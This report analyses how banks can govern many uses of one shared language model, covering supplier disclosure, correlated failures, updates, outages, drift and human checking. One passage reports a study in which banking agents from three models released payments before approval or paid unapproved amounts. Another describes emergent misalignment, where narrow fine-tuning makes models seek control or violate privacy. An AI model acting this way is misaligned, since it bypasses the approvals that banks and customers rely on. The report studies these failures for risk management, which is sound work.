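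Critics can fairly say that a review meant for 50 uses might produce nothing useful about any of them. A finding that the model is "suitable for business writing" wouldn't help someone reviewing its use for credit memos or payments.

The shared team can avoid this by testing only what some actual use relies on. If nobody at the bank uses the model to write poetry, the team can leave that out. The team can also report specific weaknesses and conditions instead of a general verdict, which is easier to make vague.

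This reply has limits, because most of the assurance for the two high-tier uses will still come from their own reviews. A bank with only five uses, all different, might share little across them beyond the checks on the supplier and its security. The example bank benefits more because many of its low-tier uses summarize or draft text and can fail in similar ways.

Employees may also mistake the shared review for full approval, just as they may mistake a high tier for the model for full approval. Careful wording would help a little, but controlling access would help more. The bank could give each tool its own access key only after someone has checked that use, so the tool wouldn't work if a team skipped the second review. The key could also limit the tool to the reviewed version of the model and to documents of 60 pages or fewer.

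Access keys don't stop employees from using an approved tool for new work, like the manager who used the marketing assistant for debt letters. According to Fintech News Singapore, a handbook from an industry group led by MAS advises firms to consider revisiting or adding to their first evaluation when a product goes beyond its original scope. Someone has to notice the change first, and published conditions make that easier because software can detect some breaches, such as a marketing tool receiving loan account numbers. Software is less likely to detect a loan officer pasting in a paragraph of meeting notes.

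### Suppliers that disclose too little

The handbook comes from Project MindForge, in which MAS worked with 24 banks, insurers, technology companies and other firms, including DBS, HSBC and Standard Chartered. MAS published it on 20 March 2026, while still considering comments on the guidelines. The operational volume has 173 pages of guidance and examples, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*.

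The handbook describes supplier practices that could make it difficult for a bank to do one thorough shared review. Suppliers often decline to describe their training data because they consider the information commercially sensitive, Fintech News Singapore reports. Many contracts also don't require suppliers to tell the bank when they add or change an AI component. According to the handbook, financial institutions are still generally responsible for the AI they use, whether they built it or bought it.

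The handbook's appendix has a standard form, the AI Card, that a bank can send to suppliers. The supplier uses it to describe the model, its intended use, its technical limitations, how to monitor it, and its training data. In two-layer review, the bank would need only one completed card for its language model, and the owners of all 50 uses could consult it. Because the form is standard, the bank can also easily see which fields the supplier left empty.

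The handbook describes several substitutes for the information missing from the empty boxes. A supplier that won't say how it trained a model may offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the bank's costs if, for instance, the model infringes someone's copyright. This gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but the money arrives after the damage and may not win back customers. An outside auditor can inspect controls that the supplier won't show the bank and report whether they meet a recognized standard. The bank can also do "compensatory testing", which means running the model through a range of scenarios to learn what the supplier hasn't disclosed.

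Each substitute suits a different kind of missing information. The bank's own testing is a better measure of how well the model reads loan files than the supplier's scores, because the model's training data may have included the questions from a public test. The bank needs an auditor to find out who at the supplier can read its data, since testing can't show that. But an auditor's report from March doesn't help the bank predict how a version released in June will handle brackets.

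Financial firms told MAS they weren't sure when such testing becomes necessary. The draft guidelines called for it when a supplier's disclosures were "inadequate", and ASIFMA asked what that meant for commercial and open-source models. A bank could settle this itself by listing, for each tier, the information it must have and the substitutes it will accept. Fintech News Singapore suggests putting such a policy on one page. The example bank might accept an indemnity alone for slogans, but require both an auditor's report and its own tests for credit memos.

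ASIFMA also asked MAS to apply the guidelines only to AI that a firm buys directly, and not to AI that a supplier uses to provide some other service. That would have spared banks many reviews, since most suppliers will soon use AI somewhere. It would also have excluded cases like the contract-checking software that runs on another company's language model. MAS seems not to have agreed, at least on accountability. Firms will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

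Unannounced changes are the hardest gap to fill, because the second layer relies on a description of the model that may no longer be true. ASIFMA's members reported frequent changes of this kind to third-party AI products. They proposed that any duty to give notice focus on general-purpose suppliers that a firm contracts with directly, such as the maker of ChatGPT. That proposal fits two-layer review, since one notice to the shared team would cover every use. Fintech News Singapore expects most suppliers to accept a notification clause if a customer asks, which may be optimistic for a small bank that buys a large AI company's standard service.

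A bank that can't get notice of new versions could run the same 100 test documents through the model every night and compare the answers with the correct ones. If a new version misread brackets in 5% of such documents, the chance of at least one error in the first night's run would be about 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If it misread them in 0.5%, the chance would be about 39%, and the bank might need several nights to notice. That delay is tolerable for slogans and meeting notes. For an agent that releases payments, the bank would do better to insist on a fixed version or find another supplier.

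## Do failures spread from one use to another?

Testing the shared model is worthwhile only if its failures tend to affect several uses. If the model misreads brackets wherever they appear, one nightly test protects both the credit memos and the payments agent. But if most failures start in a single tool's instructions or documents, a bank loses little by grading each use separately, and the shared review is mostly extra work.

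Researchers have rarely tried to measure the beta-factor model's β, the share of failures with a common cause, for two uses of one language model. Most published studies compare two different models' wrong answers on the same exam, which is much easier. Those studies help a bank decide whether to buy a second supplier's model. They are less useful for predicting whether the bank's marketing tool and credit memo tool will fail together, because the two tools never answer the same questions.

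### Errors that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. One leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picking. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picking.

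Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer on more than a third of the questions they both missed. Still, the size of the gap suggests that different models share many weaknesses.

Changing supplier made little difference. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added nearly 7 percentage points. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

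Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overestimates the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a bank has one model check another's credit memos, the second model would therefore miss some of the errors.

This suggests that a bank splitting its 50 uses between two suppliers would still have some common-cause failures, but none of this gives a value for β.

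### One model in several tasks

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, came closer to the bank's question. They adapted one general-purpose model to several tasks and checked whether the resulting tools failed the same people or groups. For two tasks, their measure is

H = Pr(both fail) / (Pr(first fails) × Pr(second fails))

where Pr means "the chance that". A value of 1 means that the failures coincide only as often as luck would make them. H is the same kind of multiple that came to 25 for the example bank's two high-tier uses.

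One experiment used photographs of celebrities for two tasks, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces. The tools trained from scratch had the most failures in common, which surprised Bommasani and colleagues. They had expected tools built on a shared model to fail on the same photographs more often.

Among the tools that did use a shared model, failures coincided most when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a small extra layer for each task. Failures coincided much less when the researchers retrained the whole model each time. Four text tasks, including sorting film reviews and news articles, gave a similar result, but the researchers could only compare failure rates for men and women because these tasks had no individuals in common.

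A bank that licenses a language model usually steers it with instructions without changing the model itself. This is closer to the study's unchanged model than to its retrained one, so the bank may be in the situation where failures coincide most. This inference is weak, because the study's models were tiny by current standards and the researchers didn't steer them with written instructions.

The same study also tested the effect of sharing data, using records of 1,000 German loans. The researchers trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether it was above a certain size. When both models learned from the same records, they generally failed the same people more often than when each learned from different records. Their error rates were nearly identical either way, so a validator who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed this effect.

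In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight small language models further on each of four tasks: judging the tone of financial news, judging the tone of tweets about finance, recognizing emotions in tweets, and sorting news articles by topic. Li and Sarna work at Munich Re, a reinsurer, which has an interest in losses that occur together.

Base models with higher error rates on one of the first three tasks tended to have higher error rates on the other two. The pattern was weaker for sorting news by topic. The first three tasks all concern the mood of a text, so similarity between tasks seems to matter. At the example bank, meeting summaries and credit memos might share more weaknesses with each other than either shares with complaint sorting.

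But each of these correlations compares average error rates across only eight base models. They suggest that a weaker base model would make several similar tools worse at once. They don't show that two tools on the same base model fail on the same document or on the same day, which is what β describes.

### Four models at a simulated bank

The best recent evidence on banking work comes from *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. The models worked as agents that had to look up records, get approvals, post transactions and report what they had done. Each model tried each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all.

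Success depended heavily on the task. On the 25 tasks given as a single instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol fully completed 55% of its attempts. It passed all eight attempts on eight of these tasks and failed all eight on five. If it had the same 55% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight or failed all eight on only about one task in a hundred.

The models also had different strengths. On a task that involved holding funds until someone had verified the recipient, Sol passed all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 passed none. On another, whose instructions changed partway through, Grok passed six and Sol passed none. Even within one task, a model could do well on one part and poorly on another. After a truck sale, Claude Opus 5.5 divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but met the requirement for reporting on the truck's title in only four. Sol met the title requirement every time but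 divided the money correctly only twice.

People who favor grading each use can take a lot from this. A validator who had watched Sol complete one task eight times out of eight would have learned very little about the next. (The results also show that errors within a single use come in clusters. A tool that fails all eight attempts at a task will probably fail the next hundred as well.)

Some failures did recur in different tasks, and one of them is alarming for a bank. Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which an agent needed approval before it moved money:

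| Model | Attempts in which it moved money | Attempts that broke the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 17 (27%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 13 (21%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 (18%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 |

Most of these agents paid before anyone had approved the payment, and some paid a different amount than was approved. The violations occurred in seven of the nine tasks, though the totals don't show how evenly each model's violations were spread. Because they occurred in so many tasks for three models and never for the fourth, they look more like a property of the model than of the task. A bank that ran several payment tools on Gemini would want to find this failure once, in a shared review, rather than separately in each tool.

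All four models also made another error, so using several suppliers wouldn't have protected the bank from it. In a task about returned goods, they subtracted a processing fee from a customer's refund and then charged the fee again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts, and in most of them the customer ended up $344.20 short.

The study is limited because its banks are simulated and language models helped write the tasks and grade the results. Grok also played the bank employee who answered the agents' questions, including in tasks where Grok itself had no recorded failures. Each model's version stayed the same across attempts, so the results don't show what happens when a new defect appears.

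Limited evidence also suggests that stronger models behave more uniformly across tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave Llama-405B, an open model, a consistency score of 0.348 when it repeated the same task but only 0.071 across different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as consistent across tasks as within one. Both models are old. If the pattern holds for newer ones, a larger share of their failures may appear in several uses.

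### When the supplier updates the model

An update reaches every use at once, sometimes without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how suppliers change a hosted model, its safety rules or the servers behind it without changing the address customers connect to. Customers can then see lower accuracy, more refusals, or output in a format their other software can't read.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared individual answers from old and new versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, math problems and programming tasks. In the study's five main updates, the new version's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher, but each update also turned some right answers wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old version chose the blue whale, the expected answer,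 but the new version chose the howler monkey.

In every update tested on one set of programming problems, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems the old version had solved, even though it was better on average. Each old version had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its successor failed between 10 and 17 of those.

Sheng and Lu then tried to predict which answers would break. No signal worked best on every task. The new model's own confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often with programming and hard math. They also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly improved results in only one of the three cases they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points. The benefit was limited because the old version's answers also replaced some that the new version had got right.

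So an update would change all 50 of the example bank's uses on the same day, but the damage seems to be scattered. A few credit memos might get worse while most got better, and the slogans might not change noticeably. The study doesn't show how often two uses would get seriously worse together, because it didn't check whether updates that broke many answers in one task also broke many in another. It also covers only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of which reason at length before answering.

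A bank can reduce the risk that an update harms a model's output by stating its requirements in the instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 against various requirements. In 22.9% of cases, an update made a model less likely to meet the requirement. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common when the instructions didn't state the requirement. For example, one minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text and 14% less likely to mention customer support when the instructions didn't ask for these things.

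If the lending team instructs its tool to "list every loss and mark it as a loss", the tool is more likely to keep working after an update than one that relied on the old version to do this without being told. Careful instructions can therefore protect a particular use from the effects of a shared update. If two teams leave out the same instruction, their tools might get worse at the same time.

An update can also change results without producing an obvious error. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tested language models from seven developers on 13 measures that accounting and finance researchers use such models to extract from text, and found that the numbers depended on the model used. A bank that compared this year's borrowers with last year's could mistake the effect of a new model for a change in the borrowers.

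### Training for one task that affects others

A bank can cause a common failure itself by fine-tuning the shared model, which means training it further for one job. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes an extreme case called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. Models trained to write insecure computer code tend to seek control and violate people's privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend directly harmful things. Researchers have found the effect in model families of different kinds and sizes, even when the extra training adjusts only a tiny part of the model.

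Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that a change made for one use can damage others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the extra training could predict how well it would do on particular questions afterwards. Some evidence also points to a common mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the places inside each model that seemed most involved, and three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model. It is still unclear why the effects of such narrow training spread so far.

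The experiments use deliberately harmful examples, which a bank wouldn't choose, but it might train a model on ten years of credit memos without noticing that some contained terrible advice. The bank can limit the damage cheaply by fine-tuning a separate copy for the lending team and leaving the other 49 uses on the original. It has no such control over the further training the supplier does before a release.

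### Do general test results carry over to finance?

The shared review also depends on whether a model that does well on general tests does well on particular financial tasks. Researchers usually measure this with a rank correlation, which compares the order of models on two tests. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared models' average accuracy on finance questions with their accuracy on each separate skill:

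| Field | Commercial models, mean rank correlation | Open models, mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Personal finance | 0.80 | 0.64 |

A commercial model that does well overall will therefore usually do well on a given skill. *FinMR* (2025), which tests financial reasoning about text and images, reports more mixed results. Performance on several core skills, such as math and investment, was positively correlated, but a few other skills had low or even negative correlations with the rest.

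*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) ranked ten models on how they affect the people who use them. The rankings mostly agreed across its 26 benchmarks of good effects, with a median correlation of 0.73. The financial benchmark was the most striking exception, at −0.57, but a correlation of that size among only ten models could easily be chance, especially when it is the lowest of 26.

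For some banking work, there are few public test results to compare. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public tests of 288 models into 38 areas of banking and found plenty of results relevant to coding and general reasoning but few relevant to compliance or financial crime. Hudson, who works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, advises banks to treat public test scores in those areas as weak evidence and rely more on their own tests.

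These correlations support using a shared review to choose a model and rule out poor ones. They are a bad guide to common-cause failure, because a ranking can't reveal a defect that every model has. If all four models in Rupawalla's study charged a fee twice, their ranking would stay the same.

### When the whole service fails

Outages are the clearest example of one fault affecting many uses. On Saturday 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT, Codex (its coding agent) and the API through which other companies' software uses its models. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), the update changed how requests traveled between its systems in a way that was incompatible with a service already in use. That service could no longer fetch essential user data, so logins, conversations, image generation and other features that depended on it failed.

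Engineers reversed the update after about 50 minutes. They also tried to block it from going out again, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system that nobody had known about until then. An automated process then reinstalled the same faulty update, which caused a second disruption of about 35 minutes.

Two days earlier, on a Thursday, a longer disruption had occurred during the US working day. A supplier of network infrastructure accidentally extended routine maintenance to equipment that carried traffic in and out of its regions. OpenAI (2026) reported errors from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time, with a partial recovery in between. Because the fault originated with OpenAI's supplier, a bank might not avoid such a failure by switching to another AI company that relied on the same infrastructure.

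Switching between one supplier's models may not help much either. In March, a fault in OpenAI's system for assigning computing capacity raised error rates for about 30 minutes on several models at once, including GPT-4.1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, though some were affected more than others (OpenAI, 2026). The disruption was partial in all three incidents, and OpenAI's reports don't include the share of business customers affected.

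A drop in a shared model's quality can be harder to notice than an outage. In August and September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models, and the problem at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Users had begun to complain in August, and Anthropic's public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), wasn't marked as resolved until 17 September. A bank whose tools all ran on an affected model could have had slightly worse work from many of them for weeks, with no error message.

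Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, made similar complaints of falling quality for six weeks in 2026, but the cause was more local. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three changes in the product around the model, each of which affected different users at different times. The model itself and the API were unaffected. A bank that used Claude Code and also ran its credit memos through the API would have had trouble only with Claude Code. If it had blamed the model, it would have tested the model when the fault was in the product.

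### What this implies for the shared fraction

The studies don't support a single β for all of a bank's uses. For outages, the shared fraction is probably close to 100% among uses that rely on the same service, but a shared outage counts only if it does serious harm in each use. A payments agent that stops for an hour may miss a deadline, while a credit memo can usually wait until later that day.

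For wrong answers, β seems likely to be much lower, and to depend on how similar the uses are. Rupawalla's results make it hard to believe that most failures are common to every task. A value near zero is also hard to believe, since three of the four models broke approval rules and the problem appeared in most of the audited tasks. The 50% that gave the example bank its 25-fold increase looks too high for wrong answers in uses as different as slogans and payments. For two tools that both read financial figures, about 5% or 10% seems more plausible, but that is a guess, and no study here measures it.

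The overall β can be high even when the β for wrong answers is modest. Suppose two agents both have to run on time, and outages that hit both cause 20% of each one's serious failures. If 5% of the other failures have a common cause, the overall β is 24% (20% + 5% × 80%). With the 2% yearly chance of failure used earlier, both agents would fail in the same year about 13 times as often as if their failures were independent.

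No one appears to have published a β for any bank's uses of a language model. The closest work in subject is by Li and colleagues, but their correlations between average error rates can't be converted into a β.

A bank could estimate part of β itself by counting ordinary mistakes, because serious joint failures, which might come once in a century, are too rare to wait for. Suppose it runs the same 1,000 sets of company accounts through two of its tools, and each tool gets 100 wrong. If the errors were independent, both tools would be wrong on about 10 sets. If both are wrong on 20, H is 2, and solving the beta-factor formula with *p* = 10% gives a β of about 12%.

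Some of that overlap would come from accounts that are hard for any model. To see how much comes from sharing a model, the bank could move one of the tools to another supplier's model and repeat the test. If the overlap fell from 20 sets to 12, sharing a model would explain most of the excess. If it stayed at 20, the excess would come from the accounts, and using a second supplier wouldn't reduce it.

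## Can a bank keep low-stakes and high-stakes uses apart?

Even if failures rarely spread between uses, a bank that barely reviews its slogan tool has to be sure that the tool only writes slogans. Every scheme that reviews low-tier uses lightly depends on the bank knowing what its uses are and noticing when one changes. If the bank puts a use in a lower tier because people check the output, those people also have to catch mistakes. In recent surveys, far more firms report having AI policies than report the routine checks that would show whether they meet these conditions.

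### What banks record about their AI

Risk.net, a trade news service, surveyed 44 banks in 2026 for a benchmarking study, *Model Risk*. Some of the banks have only 25–74 models in their inventories, while one of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999. Most of the banks have set up committees to govern AI, but responsibility for AI is split among several teams.

About a third of the banks keep no logs for their generative AI models. Roughly half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or to investigate after something goes wrong, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Only one, a specialist European lender, records and reviews all of its models' inputs and outputs.

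The larger banks concentrate on higher-risk uses when they review logs. That is sensible when time is scarce, but it leaves out the tools most likely to be used for riskier work than they were graded for. If the example bank read only the logs of its credit memo tool and payments agent, it would not see the marketing assistant writing letters about overdue loans.

Some of the most flexible tools may have no materiality tier at all. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and other generative AI applications by classing them as productivity tools rather than models. An employee can use such an assistant to tidy up an email or to judge a borrower's accounts, and the label fits only the first use.

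ProSight's *Professionals assess practice under SR 11-7*, an industry survey report, describes more institutions moving AI into inventories separate from their other models. A separate inventory is easier to design around uses, but a bank could then miss that a language model's summary feeds an ordinary credit model, because the two models are on different lists. Development is scattered too. In McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, 32% of European banks surveyed let each business area find and develop its own generative and agentic AI uses, and only 25% gave all of this work to a central team.

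The largest recent official survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, which included insurers and investment firms as well as banks, 105 completed the full questionnaire. The first four figures below come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and the last two from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

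| What firms reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
| Ongoing monitoring | About half |
| Testing for leaks | About half |
| Periodic reviews of systems | About half |
| A deep understanding of the third-party AI they use | 24% |
| Relying mainly on suppliers' assurances about that AI | 81% |

The gap between the first row and the next three is the most worrying for anyone who wants to grade by use. A firm can require staff to report a change of use, but if it neither monitors its systems nor reviews them periodically, it will learn of the change only if somebody reports it. The last two rows are a problem for the shared review, because they suggest that most firms would start one with little information beyond the supplier's own claims.

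The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks on their use of AI for credit scoring and fraud detection. In its November 2025 supervision newsletter, the ECB described new committees, AI units and policies, and said their effectiveness "is yet to be measured". Some of the banks were mapping their AI across the organization to find high-risk uses, though the ECB thought oversight by risk managers and auditors might need further development.

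These figures are mostly self-reported, and a firm with poor controls may not know how poor they are. They show that many firms would be slow to notice a low-tier use turning into a high-tier one, but they don't measure how often that happens.

### How a use drifts upward

Drift in a model's use rarely involves a decision that anyone would think to report. ProSight's *Prioritize these 4 processes to balance innovation and responsibility* warns that a "seemingly minor adjustment" in how a bank applies a model can cause harm, and gives the example of a bank reusing a fraud detection model to decide on loans. With a language model, the adjustment can be as small as a change to a screen.

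Suppose the example bank has a tool that drafts replies to customers who ask for more time to repay. At first, employees have to click a button to see the draft. Few do, and the bank puts the tool in the low tier. Then, to save employees the click, a software update makes the draft appear automatically in the reply box. Employees now have to delete the draft to write their own reply, and most won't when they're busy. The model, instructions and task have not changed, but the tool has gone from influencing a few replies to writing nearly all of them.

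Next, employees stop reading the drafts closely. This is hard to see from outside because employees still approve each reply and their names still appear on it. Then somebody copies a reply into the customer's file, where a loan officer later finds the model's polite phrase "the customer's difficulties are temporary" and treats it as a colleague's judgment.

Agents can drift through their tools. An agent that reads customer records to answer questions is much more dangerous once it can edit them, and adding that ability may take a developer a few minutes. This kind of drift is likely to become more common, because banks are adopting agents quickly. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), which follows public announcements by 50 banks, counted agents as 31% of new AI uses in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% in the quarter before. (Banks announce what they want investors to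 notice, so the true share may be lower.)

Few firms let AI agents take the most serious actions. In the UK survey, no more than 9% of firms had, or expected to have within a year, agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs don't let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网. The example bank's payments agent would therefore put it in a small minority. Most firms seem able to keep at least this boundary by not giving agents permission to take these actions.

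But the same survey also gives reason for caution. Firms most often used agents for decision support, which 80% reported. An agent that recommends refusing a loan counts as decision support even if the employee reviewing its recommendations approves every one.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that human checking was breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). By May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, also had doubts about human checking and were suggesting that it mattered more for firms to keep overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Accountability gives managers a reason to make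 the checks work, but they still need a way to know whether the checks are working.

Experiments outside banking suggest that they often don't. In the 2023 study *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that the AI tended to get wrong. The consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion.

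About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after some training in how to use it. The task is fairly similar to a credit memo, since the important fact was in someone's notes and the numbers suggested a different answer. The trained group's result suggests that a bank shouldn't count on a short training course to make its loan officers more skeptical.

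Dratsch and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, also from 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

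Neither study tested loan officers, and both are old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people who see an error once a month probably check less carefully than people who see one every day, so the overall effect could be better or worse. A bank can't use either study to estimate what share of errors its own staff catch, but it also can't assume they catch nearly all of them.

The share of errors that loan officers catch matters for the grade. Suppose the credit memo tool makes a serious error in 4% of memos. If loan officers catch 70% of these errors, 1.2% of memos still contain one when they reach the people who decide on the loan. If the officers catch only 20%, 3.2% of memos do.

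WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks in the Risk.net study used tools to formally monitor whether human checks on generative AI were effective. Such monitoring was more common among the largest banks. Among global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system, four of the six that answered tracked measures such as hit rates, escalations and errors detected. Two newer, smaller "challenger" banks also did so.

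Even those measures can mislead. If loan officers corrected 40 memos in January and 10 in June, the tool may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading. The bank could check by planting a known error in each of 40 memos over three months and counting how many the officers catch, then removing the rest before anyone decides on a loan. Airports run a similar test when they show security staff images of weapons that aren't in the bag. If the officers catch 28 of the 40 errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 55% and 82%. That range is wide, but it's enough to show that the bank shouldn't lower the tool's grade on the assumption that people catch nearly everything.

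### Holding the boundary with software

People don't reliably notice drift, so a bank will want software to do some of the monitoring. The main tool is a gateway, a server that every request to the language model has to pass through. If each of the 50 uses has its own key, the gateway can record which use each request came from, who made it, which version of the model answered, and which tools an agent called. The bank can then compare what a use does with what its inventory entry allows.

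The gateway works best together with three other controls, and each of them misses something:

| Control | What it can stop or detect | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access rights for each use | An invoice agent trying to release a payment | A wrong figure that an employee acts on |
| A gateway that logs requests by use | New users, a jump in volume, a new tool | Text that someone copies out afterwards |
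| Blocked data routes | Loan account numbers going to the marketing assistant | The same customer's story without the number |
| Triggers for regrading | A recorded change that passes a set limit | Employees who no longer read what they approve |

Access rights are the strongest of these because they don't depend on anyone noticing anything. But they don't control text, and most of the example bank's uses produce only text.

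A trigger is a rule that sends a use back for grading when something in the log changes. A simple rule to regrade any tool when someone outside the owner's department starts using it would have caught the marketing assistant in its first week. For volume triggers, the bank should compare current volume with the volume on the day of the last grading. If the trigger instead reacts to a 50% rise over the previous month, a use that grows by 10% a month will never set it off, even though it more than doubles in eight months.

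Some changes show up only in the content of requests. The bank could have a second model read the requests and flag any that look high-stakes, but this would produce many false alarms. Suppose the 40 low-tier uses make 8,000 requests a day, and 40 of those requests concern something serious, such as a customer's credit. If the second model catches 90% of the serious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will raise about 195 alerts a day, of which only 36 are real. At two minutes each, the alerts would take about six and a half hours to read.

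Random sampling takes less work and works well for detecting drift, because the bank only has to notice that a use has changed, not find every instance. If 2% of a tool's requests have become high-stakes, a reviewer who reads 50 random requests a month has a 64% chance of seeing at least one in the first month (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and a 95% chance within three months. Covering all 40 low-tier uses means reading 2,000 requests a month, which takes about 33 hours at a minute each.

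None of this helps with requests that never reach the gateway. An assistant built into office software may connect directly to its supplier, and the contract-checking product described earlier has its own connection to a language model. The logs also contain whatever employees typed, including customers' details, so the bank has to protect the logs too.

The bank also has to decide what happens after a trigger goes off. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a warning that pulling AI offline during payments or fraud screening, with nothing to replace it, is itself an incident. The suggested alternative is to slow the system down, restrict what it can do, bring in a person, and only then stop it. Risk.net found that many banks don't document failure plans even for their top-tier models, and that banks often validate models rigorously before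 launch but handle breaches ad hoc afterwards. Controls are therefore weakest after launch, when drift happens.

### What examiners have been asking

US supervisors started asking about much of this before they had published any guidance on generative AI for their own examiners. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun using routine examinations to ask banks to map how they use AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks, and sanctions screening, according to The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), another version of the same story, reports further questions about which data the systems can access, human oversight, kill switches, and how a bank would leave a supplier after a breach. The story relies on unnamed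 people familiar with the examinations, so it is better evidence of what examiners asked than of how many banks they asked.

In the UK, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to compare their uses of AI with the examples, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

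A map of AI in lending would include the example bank's credit memo tool. It might well omit the meeting tool, where the haulage company's warning disappeared, because nobody at the bank considers that tool part of lending. An examiner would learn more by tracing each paragraph in a few finished loan files to its source. Stanley recommends something similar, arguing that governance has to cover how outputs shape decisions and where they go before they reach a customer.

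### Are existing powers enough?

KPMG's *Adopting Disruptive Tech & AI* (2025) reports that federal regulators generally consider their existing legal authority sufficient to supervise banks' use of AI, and Bowman has pointed to existing risk frameworks. Examiners can already ask for records, test controls and require a bank to fix what they find. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank monitors, tests and challenges generative AI, whatever SR 26-2 leaves out. New rules written around today's products might also be out of date within a year or two.

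The survey figures don't really contradict this view. They show weak controls at banks, such as missing logs, which an examiner can find and tell a bank to correct. Asking banks to do more for every model would also add to their workload. Banks in the Risk.net study complained that their lower-risk models already face excessive reviews, and that their teams are taking on more AI work without more resources.

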